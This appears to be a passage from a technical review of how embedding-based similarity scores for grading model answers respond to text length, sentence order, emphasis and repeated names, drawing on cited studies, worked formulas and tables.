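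Renormalising causes the reversal. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine equals 1 minus half the squared distance between them. If two typical stories each lie 0.1 from the mean vector, in directions at right angles to each other, the squared distance between them is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 and their cosine is 0.99. Two unusual stories that each lie 0.5 from the mean, also at right angles, have a squared distance of 0.50 and a cosine of 0.75. Subtracting the mean leaves vectors of length 0.1 and 0.5, and renormalising makes them all the same length, so both pairs now have a cosine of 0. If the angle between the typical stories' directions from the mean were slightly larger than a right angle, that pair would look less alike than the unusual pair.

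In Doshi and Hauser's data, the stories written with an AI idea lay closer to the mean, so renormalising magnified their small differences most. Measuring each story's squared distance from the centre of its own group, without renormalising, recovered the original effect. The same problem could arise in a benchmark if one model's answers were more typical than another's.

### More words or more varied content?

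Researchers disagree about why the embeddings of long texts crowd together. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), who named the effect in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, attribute it to attention, the step in which an encoder updates each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. They describe attention as a low-pass filter, because repeated averaging reduces the differences between tokens and keeps what they have in common. The filtering gets stronger as the text gets longer, so on this account length alone can make two texts' embeddings more alike.

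Gao and colleagues, whose formula for dilution appeared above, argue that the cause is pooling over varied content. In their Theorem 2, they replace each vector in a collection with the average of itself and k others chosen at random. The new vectors are closer together on average than the old ones, and get closer as k increases, because the randomly chosen vectors pull every average towards the mean of the whole collection.

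The proof covers only dot products, where the guaranteed change for n vectors is at most about 1/n, or 0.0002 for a collection of 5,000. The larger effect comes from the lengths of the averaged vectors. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, and the cosine divides by the length of the resulting average. Gao and colleagues make this point but don't calculate the size of the effect, which a simple case shows.

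Take two unrelated texts with k sentences each. Let the average cosine be w between sentences of the same text and s between sentences of different texts. The product of the two averaged vectors is then s. Each averaged vector has a squared length of (1 + (k − 1)w)/k, by the same expansion as for dilution. Dividing gives the cosine between the texts:

$$\frac{ks}{1+(k-1)w}$$

If w is 0.5 and s is 0.3, two unrelated sentences score 0.30, two unrelated four-sentence texts score 0.48, and two unrelated ten-sentence texts score 0.55. As the texts get longer, the score approaches s/w, or 0.60. If s were 0, the score would stay at 0 at any length. Averaging can make unrelated texts look more alike only if their sentence embeddings are already somewhat similar, which anisotropy guarantees.

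Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, make a similar calculation for tokens. They model each token's vector as a part common to all tokens plus random noise. Averaging more tokens cancels more of the noise, so the mean-pooled vectors of any two long texts end up close to the common part. For texts of m and n tokens, they get an expected cosine of about

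$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}}$$

where ρ is the squared size of the noise divided by the squared length of the common part. They checked this on random vectors with no text behind them, and similarity still varied with length.

The formula overestimates the similarity of long real comments. If we choose ρ so that the formula gives DeBERTa's 0.904 for ten-word comments, it predicts 0.993 for 150-word ones, but Liu and Shu measured 0.968. This is probably because the tokens of one comment also share a topic, which averaging doesn't cancel. In the sentence formula, this corresponds to w being larger than s, which keeps the limit below 1.

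Gao and colleagues also measured the average distance between embeddings in the altered collections from their search experiment. Besides the repeated and consecutive sentences, these collections included texts that joined each sentence to random other sentences.

| How each text grew | What changed | Effect on the distance between texts |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the sentence | Length only | Falls slowly |
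| Adding the next sentences | Length and some variety | Falls faster |
| Adding random sentences | Length and the most variety | Falls about three times as far as with repetition |

The factor of three comes from abstracts of scientific papers encoded with bge-large. The three methods ranked in the same order with e5-large and mpnet, and for the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The mpnet result corrects the impression the Reddit figures could give that length doesn't affect SemScore's encoder.

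This is good evidence that variety matters more than the number of words. But repetition still produced about a third of the effect of random sentences. Pooling can't explain that part, because when a text repeats one sentence, w is 1 and the formula gives s at every length. Something else in the encoder must respond to length, and attention is a plausible candidate.

Gao and colleagues also object that encoders differ greatly in how tightly they crowd the same sentences, which length can't explain. That is true, but Zhou and colleagues want to explain why long texts crowd together more than short ones within a single encoder. The two accounts are also closer than the dispute suggests, since attention is a form of averaging and Gao and colleagues count it as pooling.

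### What happens when an answer repeats itself?

If a model pads its answers with restatements, the effect on their scores depends on which account is right. If the pooling account is right, the padding barely changes an answer's embedding, so its score should hardly change. If the attention account is right, the extra tokens move the embedding towards the region where long texts gather. That should make the answer more similar to other long texts, including irrelevant ones, and could make it less similar to a short reference answer outside that region.

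Repetition can have a large effect in some encoders. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, trained a small encoder on pairs of Quora questions, which averaged about 14 tokens. They then repeated each text in a pair 100 times. The cosine similarity between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42, although the repetition added no content. For two questions closer in meaning, about natural language processing and computational linguistics, the similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.63. The gap between the two pairs therefore shrank from 0.44 to 0.21.

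Xiao and colleagues explain this partly through attention. The encoder puts a special token at the start of each text. This token appears only once however often the text repeats, so its share of the attention falls and the other tokens' share rises. Words that already dominated the text gain the most, and the remaining tokens' vectors move closer to theirs. This explains why the tokens within a text become more alike. It doesn't by itself explain why two different texts do, but a second finding helps. Training had spread the embeddings of short texts widely, and lengthening the texts crowded their embeddings together again. An encoder trained only on short questions may therefore have a low similarity floor only for short texts.

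The same repetition had the opposite effect on the encoder before it was trained on Quora questions, so a general rule about restatements is unlikely to hold. The amount of repetition also matters. A hundred copies of a question is far outside normal use, and Gao and colleagues found a milder effect with at most ten copies of a sentence. Both groups copied sentences word for word, whereas a model usually restates a point in new words, which adds a little variety as well as length.

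Length also seems to affect some embeddings in a way that a simple correction can remove. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), a study of economic growth, compared a million random pairs of publication titles and found that similarity rose steadily with the length of both titles. When a pair's average word count was 2.7 times as high, its cosine similarity was about 0.014 higher, after allowing for subject and year. Removing the part of each embedding that a linear formula could predict from length eliminated this rise. This supports the earlier objection to Foland's test, that many weak correlations with length can add up.

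### Long answers against short and long references

Dilution and the rising floor don't contradict each other, because they affect different pairs of texts. Dilution lowers the score of a correct answer that contains a short reference answer among much other text, while the rising floor raises the score of an answer unrelated to the reference. The same averaging causes both, as we can see by continuing the earlier example. Sentences in the same text again have a cosine of 0.5, and unrelated sentences have one of 0.3.

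| Sentences in the answer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, one-sentence reference | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Unrelated answer, one-sentence reference | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Unrelated answer, reference of the same length | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

With a one-sentence reference, a correct answer's score falls as the answer gets longer, while an unrelated answer's score rises. The gap between them shrinks by about half, from 0.70 for one-sentence answers to 0.34 for ten-sentence answers. If the reference is also long, the unrelated answer's score rises even more, because both averaged vectors are shorter. A correct answer that matches a long reference sentence for sentence would still score 1.00.

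The numbers in the table are illustrative, but measurements from a real encoder have the same pattern. In *On the size bias of text embeddings and its impact in search*, Jina AI tested its encoder jina-embeddings-v3 on a collection of 1,460 short documents that researchers use to test search engines. It compared every document with every other one, then did the same with their sentences and with blocks of ten documents joined together. The last column of the table below assumes that the cosines follow a bell curve with the mean and spread that Jina AI reports.

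| Texts compared | Average words in each | Mean cosine | Estimated share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 28 | 0.254 | 2% |
| A sentence and a document | 28 and 119 | 0.276 | 3% |
| Two documents | 119 | 0.343 | 9% |
| Two blocks of ten documents | About 1,190 | 0.658 | 96% |

Some of these pairs are probably related, especially the pairs of blocks, because two blocks of ten documents are more likely to share a subject. Some pairs in a benchmark on a single subject would probably be related too. The mean similarity between a sentence and a document is only slightly higher than between two sentences, so the baseline similarity rises mainly when both texts are long.

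A fixed pass threshold therefore sets a different standard for each question. At 0.5, about one in fifty sentence pairs would pass, compared with nearly all pairs of long blocks. Jina AI estimates that excluding irrelevant texts of that size might require a threshold as high as 0.9, which would also reject many good matches between short texts. In a benchmark that mixes one-line reference answers with page-long ones, a single threshold could fail a correct but wordy answer about the year the Vasa sank and pass an irrelevant essay on why it sank.

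## Does the order of sentences change the score?

Many encoders give more weight to text in some positions, usually the beginning. Because of this tendency, known as position bias, reordering an answer's sentences can change its score. The formulas for dilution leave this effect out because they give every sentence the same weight.

### How order affects an average

Swapping the sentences of the Vasa answer changes its embedding because the token vectors themselves change, even though mean pooling ignores their order.

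Part of the change comes from position encodings, which give the network information about each token's position. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) describes three common kinds. An absolute encoding adds a fixed vector for each position, a rotary encoding rotates each token's vector by an angle that depends on its position, and ALiBi adjusts the attention between two tokens according to their distance apart. With any of these, "1628" gets a different vector as the fifth word of the Vasa answer than as the sixteenth.

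Attention matters too, because it mixes content from one sentence into the token vectors of another. If tokens throughout the text draw heavily on the opening, the vectors of the last sentence partly represent the first. The average still weights every token equally, but more of the vectors in it include content from the opening.

Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, found this pattern in jina-embeddings-v3, which uses mean pooling. They averaged the token vectors of one passage inside a long document and compared the average with the embedding of that passage on its own. The two were similar for the first passage and less similar for later ones.

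With first-token pooling, a sentence's weight in the embedding depends on how much attention the first token gives it. Schuhmacher and colleagues examined this in mGTE, an encoder from Alibaba, by dividing each text into blocks of 128 tokens. The first block received the most attention. When they rescaled the attention so that each block received the same total, later passages gained weight in the embedding and the first passage lost some. Attention therefore causes at least part of this encoder's bias toward early passages, although the pattern of attention didn't fully match the bias.

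Text-generating models also depend on order because they process text from left to right. The first sentence of an answer gets its vectors without any information from the second, and swapping the sentences reverses this. *ReverseEOL* uses this difference by embedding each text twice, once normally and once with its words in reverse order, and averaging the two embeddings. With LLaMA-2-7B, this raised the average result on seven sentence-similarity tests from 74.9 to 78.7 out of 100. The second embedding must have contained information that the first lacked, although reversing the order of all the words is a much bigger change than swapping two sentences.

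Last-token pooling can also favour the end of a text. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, removed a third of a text at a time and measured how far the embedding moved. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small text-generating model they had not yet trained as an encoder, removing the last third moved the embedding by 0.102, compared with 0.014 for the first third and 0.010 for the middle.

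### What unequal weights do to a score

Suppose an answer has three sentences, each pair of which has a cosine of 0.5, and the reference answer is identical to one of them. The encoder gives the sentences weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in order of position. If c is the cosine between any two sentences and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, the score when the matching sentence is in position i is

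$$\frac{c+(1-c)\,w_i}{\sqrt{c+(1-c)\,(w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2)}}$$

The numerator is the dot product of the matching sentence and the weighted average. The denominator is the length of the weighted average, which in this example is √0.69, or about 0.83.

| Position of the matching sentence | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.72 |

With equal weights, the score would be 0.82 in every position. With this encoder, a model would score 0.90 if it answered the question and then added two sentences of background, but 0.72 if it gave the same background first.

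The gap is smaller when the sentences are more alike. If their cosines were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the scores for the first and third positions would be 0.96 and 0.90. The sentences of a real answer share a subject, so their order probably matters less than the order of unrelated passages.

A longer reference answer also reduces the effect. If the reference contains all three sentences, its embedding also gives the most weight to its opening. With the original cosines of 0.5, an answer in the same order scores 1.00. Swapping the last two sentences lowers the score to 0.99, swapping the first two lowers it to 0.97, and reversing all three lowers it to 0.93. An answer then loses most when it starts with a different point from the reference. The choice of which point to put first is often arbitrary, as it is for the Vasa question, which asks both when and why the ship sank.

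### How much do encoders favour the beginning?

In one of the early measurements, Lee and colleagues took 200 texts from each of five collections, including product reviews, essays and abstracts of medical papers, and inserted meaningless placeholder text at the beginning, middle or end. They then measured the cosine between each altered text and its original. The table gives their averages for insertions a fifth as long as the original text.

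| Position encoding | Inserted at the beginning | Inserted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| ALiBi | 0.981 | 0.999 |

These averages probably exaggerate the bias. Some of the encoders accept only 512 tokens, and Lee and colleagues cut off the end of longer texts to fit. Some essays were far longer than that, so placeholder text at the end of them never reached the encoder and couldn't change the embedding.

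Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The abstract gives 12.3% as the largest difference between insertions at the beginning and the end, but the results include a difference of 15.4%. The paper mentions eight encoders in some places and five in another, but lists seven. The direction of the effect is the same throughout, so it is more trustworthy than the exact sizes.

In a second test, which is more useful for answer scoring, Lee and colleagues approximated each text's embedding as a weighted sum of its sentence embeddings, using regression to find the best-fitting weights. The average R² was 0.876, so the weighted sums accounted for about 88% of the variation in the embeddings. This is good support for treating an embedding as a weighted average of its sentence embeddings, as the example above does.

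Earlier sentences tended to have larger weights. This could be because writers often put important sentences first, so Lee and colleagues randomly shuffled the sentences in each text and repeated the analysis. Sentences near the beginning still tended to get larger weights.

The tendency was clearest in texts of 5 to 15 sentences, a common length for a long-form answer. The correlation between a sentence's position and its weight was between −0.12 and −0.20 in these texts, depending on the type of position encoding, and close to zero in texts of more than 45 sentences. Even a correlation of −0.20 means position accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the weights, so a sentence's content and length must usually matter far more.

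Newer encoders show the same bias toward the beginning of a text. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) compared the embeddings of 10,000 short passages from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension dataset, with the embeddings of their beginnings, middles and ends. For text-embedding-3-large, the encoder in OpenAI's text-similarity grader, the average cosine similarity to the whole passage was 0.870 for the beginning, 0.745 for the middle and 0.725 for the end. The beginning was closest to the whole passage for all six encoders tested, but the gap between beginning and end was only 0.036 for voyage-3-large, compared with 0.144 for OpenAI's encoder.

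However, the sentences in the passages were in their natural order. An encyclopedia passage often introduces its subject at the beginning, so the beginning may resemble the whole passage more than the end does, even if the encoder has no position bias.

Schuhmacher and colleagues removed this difficulty by putting the same articles in every possible order. They built each document by joining three or more randomly chosen Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, then compared the document's embedding with the embedding of each separate article. The table shows the average cosine similarities for English documents with three articles.

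| Encoder | Pooling | First article | Second article | Third article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jina-embeddings-v3 | Mean | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| mGTE | First token | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The encoder with mean pooling had the larger drop, so averaging does not protect against position bias. The bias was stronger in most of the other languages tested. In German, the average fell from 0.86 for the first article to 0.36 for the third with jina-embeddings-v3, and from 0.94 to 0.43 with mGTE. A German benchmark may therefore need more care over sentence order than the same benchmark in English.

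These experiments are only indirect evidence about answer scores, because they compare texts with their own parts or with altered versions of themselves. A direct test would shuffle the sentences of real answers and score each version against the same reference answer. The experiment with shuffled Wikipedia articles comes closest, with a separate article representing a short reference contained in a longer answer. But each article was much longer than a typical answer, and neighbouring articles were usually unrelated, so the drop from 0.79 to 0.46 is probably much larger than the effect of moving a sentence within an answer.

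### Where does the preference come from?

Lee and colleagues suggest that position bias comes from cutting training texts to a fixed length. If developers always remove the end of a long text, the encoder is trained on early positions more often than on late ones. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing how the encoders were trained.

In *Dwell in the Beginning*, Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024) followed one encoder through three stages of training to find out when the bias appeared. The encoder first learned to fill in missing pieces of text, then to give similar embeddings to two excerpts from the same document, and finally to match search queries to relevant documents from MS MARCO.

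After the first stage, this encoder's embedding of a document was about equally close to excerpts from all parts of it. After the second, it was closest to excerpts from the beginning, with both mean pooling and the encoder's usual pooling method. The third stage made this bias stronger.

The excerpts in the second stage came from random positions, so the sampling didn't favour the beginning. Coelho and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the way people write web pages, which often state their main points first, as news stories do. You can learn more about the rest of such a page from its opening than from a later paragraph. The third stage adds a more obvious imbalance, because half of the relevant passages in their MS MARCO sample started within the first 746 characters of the document.

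This evidence is suggestive, but Coelho and colleagues didn't vary where the relevant passages were. Yu and colleagues did, by generating search queries that only the beginning, middle or end of a Wikipedia article could answer. They trained eight models as encoders, each four times, with queries about beginnings only, middles only, ends only, or an equal mix. Each training set had about 41,000 examples and the same mix of document lengths.

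The measure of search quality was nDCG@10, which is 1 when the right document comes first and falls as it moves down the top ten. In all eight models, searches worked best when the relevant text was in the position emphasised in training. The table shows the results for Qwen3-0.6B on questions about short passages.

| Training queries | Answer in the first 100 characters | Answer after 500 characters |
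|---|---|---|
| About beginnings | 0.672 | 0.407 |
| About ends | 0.415 | 0.702 |

Yu and colleagues measured sensitivity to position as the drop in performance from the best position to the worst, divided by performance at the best position. Across three benchmarks, the equal mix reduced this sensitivity by 56% to 87% compared with the most sensitive version of the same model.

The short passages differ in content as well as in the position of the answer, so Yu and colleagues also moved the same relevant text to different places in the same document. ModernBERT-base's search quality varied by 37.7 percentage points across these positions after training on beginnings, and by 0.7 points after training on the equal mix.

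Very small differences in cosine can produce such large differences in search results. In a related test with MS MARCO documents, ModernBERT-base trained on beginnings gave an average cosine of 0.658 between query and document when the relevant text came first, and at least 0.637 when it came elsewhere. A systematic shift of 0.02 could matter on a benchmark with close results, even if it looks harmless for a single answer. The average cosines of the five models in the AskReddit study differed by only 0.006.

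Factors other than training also affect which positions a model favours. GPT-2-medium gave its highest cosines to documents with the relevant text at the end, even after training on documents with it at the beginning. At least in BERT, an older encoder from Google, training determined the favoured positions only when the model had position encodings. When Yu and colleagues removed them, training on documents with the relevant text at the beginning or end no longer produced a preference, although search still worked.

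Other differences in design seem less important. According to Yu and colleagues, *PosIR* (2026), a search benchmark that records where the relevant text is in each document, found no correlation between an encoder's sensitivity to position and its size, attention mechanism or pooling method. A benchmark designer therefore has to test whether an encoder is neutral, because its technical description isn't enough to tell.

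Standard search benchmarks are also a poor guide for choosing an encoder. *PosIR* points out that they label documents as relevant without recording where the relevant text is. Yu and colleagues found that training on beginnings gave the best average result on three standard datasets, 0.393 compared with 0.345 for the equal mix. The relevant text was mostly near the beginning in two of these datasets, but the equal mix did better on the third, where the relevant text was more spread out. The encoder with the highest search score could therefore have a strong position bias.

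### Does matching tokens avoid the problem?

BERTScore matches token vectors without regard to their order, and it doesn't pool them into a single vector that the opening could dominate. If the token vectors didn't depend on context, swapping the sentences in the Vasa answer would not change its precision, recall or F1.

The encoder can still make the score depend on position. The closest evidence comes from ColBERT, a search method that also matches the separate token vectors of two texts. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* tested the encoder bge-m3 with one vector per text and with ColBERT-style matching. The table gives nDCG@10 as a percentage for both methods, for a keyword search, and for bge-reranker-v2-m3, a cross-encoder that processes the query and passage together.

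| Method | Answer in the first 100 characters | Answer after 500 characters |
|---|---|---|
| bge-m3, one vector | 84.5 | 74.6 |
| bge-m3, token matching | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 76.6 | 79.5 |
| Cross-encoder | 93.5 | 94.5 |

The keyword search, which ignores word order, did slightly better on the questions with later answers, so those questions don't seem harder in general. Position bias is therefore a more likely reason for the drop in the first row. Token matching reduced the drop by almost two thirds. On longer web texts, it reduced the difference between beginning and end by only about a third, from 8.3 points to 5.4.

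If these results carry over to answers, BERTScore should be less sensitive to sentence order than a score from pooled embeddings. So should Semantic Answer Similarity, which uses the same kind of network as the cross-encoder. The results may not carry over, because a search engine compares a short query with a passage, while a scorer often compares two texts of similar length.

### When the order is part of the answer

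Swapping the sentences of the Vasa answer doesn't change what it says, but reversing "Switch off the power, then remove the cover" makes the advice dangerous. Chronologies, recipes and proofs can also become wrong when their sentences are reordered. A scorer should lower the score only for reorderings that make an answer wrong or dangerous.

Position bias depends on where sentences are, regardless of whether their order matters. In the three-sentence example, reversing the order lowers the score to 0.93 for both a list of unrelated facts and a set of safety instructions. Token matching reduces the unwanted penalty for the list, but it also reduces the deserved penalty for the instructions.

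Earlier language models were often insensitive to word order. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) shuffled the words of one sentence in pairs that people had rated for similarity. For models trained to predict those ratings, the rank correlation between predictions and ratings fell only from 89.7 to 87.8 out of 100. In another test, models decided whether two Quora questions were duplicates. Swapping two nouns in one question left about 87% of the previously correct decisions unchanged, although a swap can turn "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?"

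In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) shuffled whole sentences in school essays and scored the results with three neural networks trained to mark such essays. The scores changed by 10%, 2% and 3%. Almost half of the essays whose scores changed got higher marks. Two experienced human raters agreed that such changes should lower the score, and often commented that they couldn't understand the altered essays.

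Neither study tested embedding scores. The models in the first processed both sentences together, and those in the second marked essays without a reference answer. Both studies are also old by the standards of the field, and later models can be more sensitive to word order. In *ReverseEOL*, LLaMA-2-7B embeddings of randomly shuffled text performed clearly worse than embeddings of normal text. That result doesn't show whether putting two complete, grammatical sentences in the wrong order would noticeably affect an encoder's embedding.

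A scorer can instead measure order separately. Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei (2026), in *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark*, do this for step-by-step plans that carry out household and office instructions. Their metric, PGOS-FA, extends an older one that ignored order. It uses embeddings to match each step in the reference plan to the most similar unused step in the model's plan, which gives a content score C. Then it calculates Kendall's tau, τ, between the orders of the matched steps. Leaving aside that the metric averages two versions of this calculation, the score is

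$$0.7\,C + 0.3\,\frac{\tau+1}{2}$$

Fully reversing the steps of a plan lowers tau from 1 to −1, which lowers the score by 0.30. Swapping the middle two steps of a four-step plan changes the order of one pair out of six, so tau falls to 0.67 and the score falls by 0.05.

Pourasghari and colleagues tested the order term by shuffling the steps of 233 reference plans, each with at least three steps. The term fell from 1.000 to an average of 0.531, close to the 0.5 expected from random order. At a weight of 0.3, this would lower the full score by about 0.14. The test confirms that the term detects reordering, but it counted every shuffled plan as wrong, including any that would still have worked.

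The order term was less helpful for finding other mistakes. On 16 plans, half of them correct, the gap between the scores of correct and wrong plans was 1.52 standard deviations with the content score alone and 1.33 with the order term included. Most of the wrong plans had the wrong object, a missing step or the wrong outcome, so their order was rarely the problem. The metric also gives no credit for order when it matches fewer than two steps, which lowers the scores of correct one-step plans.

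Kendall's tau counts every pair of steps equally. A cook has to crack the eggs before frying them, but can chop the onions before or after boiling the water. The metric would deduct the same amount for swapping either pair. To avoid this, a benchmark would need to record which steps must come before others, and deduct points only when an answer breaks that order. A question like the one about the Vasa would have no required order, so sentence order wouldn't affect the score.

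## How does emphasis change the score?

Two answers can state the same facts in the same order and still stress different ones. A writer can stress a point by giving it more space, repeating the names connected with it, or making it the subject of a sentence. In an answer about the Vasa, a writer could spend two extra sentences on how top-heavy the ship was, or repeat "the Vasa" instead of using "it". The writer could also change "A gust of wind tipped the ship over" to "The ship tipped over in a gust of wind", which makes the ship the subject instead of the wind.

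### Giving a point more space

A pooled embedding leans towards whatever fills most of the text. Suppose two facts have embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of c, and a text's embedding is their average, weighted by the share of the text that each fact takes up. If the reference answer gives the first fact a share p and the model's answer gives it a share q, the score is

$$\frac{pq+(1-p)(1-q)+c\,[\,p(1-q)+q(1-p)\,]}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2+2cp(1-p)}\;\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2+2cq(1-q)}}$$

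The table shows hypothetical scores for a reference answer that gives its main fact three times as much space as its minor fact.

| Share of the answer given to the main fact | Score if c = 0.4 | Score if c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (minor fact missing) | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 75%, as in the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0% (main fact missing) | 0.62 | 0.88 |

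The three answers in the middle rows all state both facts, but with a cosine of 0.4 their scores range from 1.00 to 0.81. The incomplete answer in the first row scores higher than the complete answer that treats the facts equally. At this cosine, an answer that leaves out the minor fact scores higher than one in which that fact fills more than about 46% of the text. As with sentence order, the effect is smaller when the embeddings are more alike.

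BERTScore should be less sensitive to how much space an answer gives each fact. Even a short mention of the gust gives the reference's words about it a close match, so recall stays high. How much each fact counts toward recall depends on its share of the reference. If a quarter of the reference's tokens describe the gust, an answer that never mentions it can lose at most about a quarter of its recall.

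### Repeating a name

The most carefully controlled evidence on repetition comes from research on document search. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested encoders that find documents by comparing a query's embedding with each document's. They built their tests from Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia texts with facts labelled as triples, such as (Albert Einstein, educated at, University of Zurich). A template turns this triple into the query "Where was Albert Einstein educated?", whose answer is the triple's last item.

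The researchers kept only facts that a single sentence of the document states in full. They also knew which other sentences contained the name in the query and which contained the answer. This let them build two documents for each query that differed mainly in one respect. Each test used 250 queries.

| Test | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The sentence with the answer, plus two that repeat the name in the query | The sentence with the answer, plus two without that name |
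| Literal wording | Uses the same form of the name as the query | Uses another form, such as "United States" for "US" |
| Brevity | Only the sentence with the answer | The same sentence, followed by the rest of the document |
| Presence of the answer | Opens with a sentence that contains the name and the answer | Opens with a sentence that contains only the name |

For each query, Fayyaz and colleagues subtracted the second document's score from the first's. They divided the average difference by its standard error to get a paired t-statistic. With 250 queries, values beyond about ±1.97 are unlikely to be due to chance.

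The first document generally scored higher in all four tests. The exception was Contriever, an encoder trained without labelled search data, which did not favour documents that contained the answer. Repetition had a weaker effect than brevity or literal wording. When the effects of mentions and length were separated, scores rose with the number of mentions and fell as documents got longer.

A large t-statistic can come from a small but very consistent difference. When the query used the short form of a name, documents that used the same form scored higher than those that used the long form (t = 14.4 in one encoder and 16.6 in another). Dividing by √250 converts these to average differences of 0.9 and 1.05 standard deviations. The preference was consistent across queries, but these figures don't measure how far the scores moved.

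In a final test, Fayyaz and colleagues combined several of these biases. One document contained the name from the query twice, followed by a sentence that mentioned the name but not the answer. For the query "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", that sentence was about the game's mixed reviews. The other document contained the answer, but in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated article. The eight retrieval models scored the document with the answer higher for only 0.4% to 8.0% of queries. The figure for ColBERT, which matches separate tokens, was 7.6%.

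This test doesn't isolate repetition. Eight of the nine sentences in the document with the answer were irrelevant, so dilution alone could explain much of the result.

The failure rate also shouldn't carry over to answer scoring. A question contains the game's name but not its publisher's, so a document can closely resemble the question without answering it. A reference answer would contain "Ubisoft", and a model's answer would score higher for including it. The retrieval models also differ from answer scorers. Some, such as Dragon+, use one encoder for queries and another for documents, and the tests compared embeddings by dot product, which depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions.

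The effect of repetition on a document's own embedding is more likely to carry over. Repeating a name probably moves the embedding closer to those of other texts about that name. Whether this raises an answer's score depends on the reference. If the reference names the Vasa once and then explains the physics of top-heavy ships, an answer that repeats "the Vasa" in every sentence could score lower.

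### How much do names weigh?

Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, compared texts directly with each other, which is closer to answer scoring. They took film plot summaries and made 20 versions of each, changing only the names. The summaries averaged 117 words and mentioned about eight people or countries each. The average cosine between versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 across 19 encoders. It was 0.77 for all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder in SemScore, and 0.78 for text-embedding-3-large.

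The higher scores are partly due to higher floors, the scores that random Wikipedia sentences get. Relative to these floors, new names lowered the score by about a fifth of the usable range with gte-large, which averaged 0.95, and by a quarter with text-embedding-3-large.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy also compare three very short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The second is the same story in slightly different words, with Jelani in place of Alejandro. In the third, Alejandro hunts the bird and eats it. For 18 of the 19 encoders, the first story was closer to the third than to the second.

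The researchers call this a bias, but only for tasks where names don't matter, and they note that an article about Albert Einstein is a different case. Most factual benchmarks resemble the Einstein article. On these benchmarks, the score should change a lot when an answer names the wrong person, but not when it uses the right name four times instead of once. An encoder that gives names a large weight is likely to change the score in both cases.

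### Which words drive similarity?

*Representation biases in sentence transformers* (Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) used regression on sentences generated from templates, such as "The cat quickly vanishes.", to estimate how much each shared element raised the cosine similarity between two sentences. The table gives the results, in standard deviations of cosine similarity, for all-mpnet-base-v2 and for BERT, which was not trained to compare sentences and whose token vectors were averaged.

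| What the two sentences share | all-mpnet-base-v2 | BERT, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 2.26 | 1.27 |
| Verb | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Adverb | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Final full stop or exclamation mark | 0.24 | 0.84 |

In the trained encoder, a shared subject counted three times as much as a shared verb. A second set of sentences also had objects, as in "The cat quickly chases the dog." Sharing both nouns in the same roles raised similarity by 2.98 standard deviations, and sharing them in swapped roles raised it by 2.85. Which noun was the subject therefore made little difference, even though swapping them changed who was chasing whom.

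In other templates, the number of words was only a rough guide to a point's weight. When the subject had a long modifier, such as "whose photo was in the papers", sharing the modifier added 1.01 in the trained encoder, while sharing the subject and object added 2.14. In averaged BERT, sharing the modifier added more (1.62, compared with 1.00). Extra detail in subordinate clauses may therefore shift a trained encoder less than the formula for space predicts. A shared object also counted about twice as much when it was a noun as when it was a pronoun, which suggests that writing "the Vasa" instead of "it" adds weight.

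Nikolaev and Padó conclude that these encoders capture a sentence's topic better than what is said about it. They suspect this comes from the training data, because questions and online conversations tend to return to the same people and things while the verbs change. Their test sentences were short and artificial, and they didn't test synonyms, but the pattern held when they replaced the words in the templates.

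Attribution methods, which trace a score back to the words behind it, can be applied to natural sentences. The method in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) starts with a text of meaningless padding tokens, changes it into the real text in small steps, and adds up each token's effect on the embedding. Doing this for two texts gives a value for every pair of tokens, one from each text, and these values add up to the similarity score.

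In a pilot study of 1,000 sentence pairs, the largest 5% of the token-pair values added up to 77% of the score on average, and these most often involved nouns and verbs. However, the standard deviation was 133 percentage points, since large positive and negative values can cancel. Explaining a score reliably required at least 78% of the token pairs. The method also requires retraining the encoder slightly. Moeller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024), in *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, removed that requirement with an approximation and found that the encoders mostly ignored negation.

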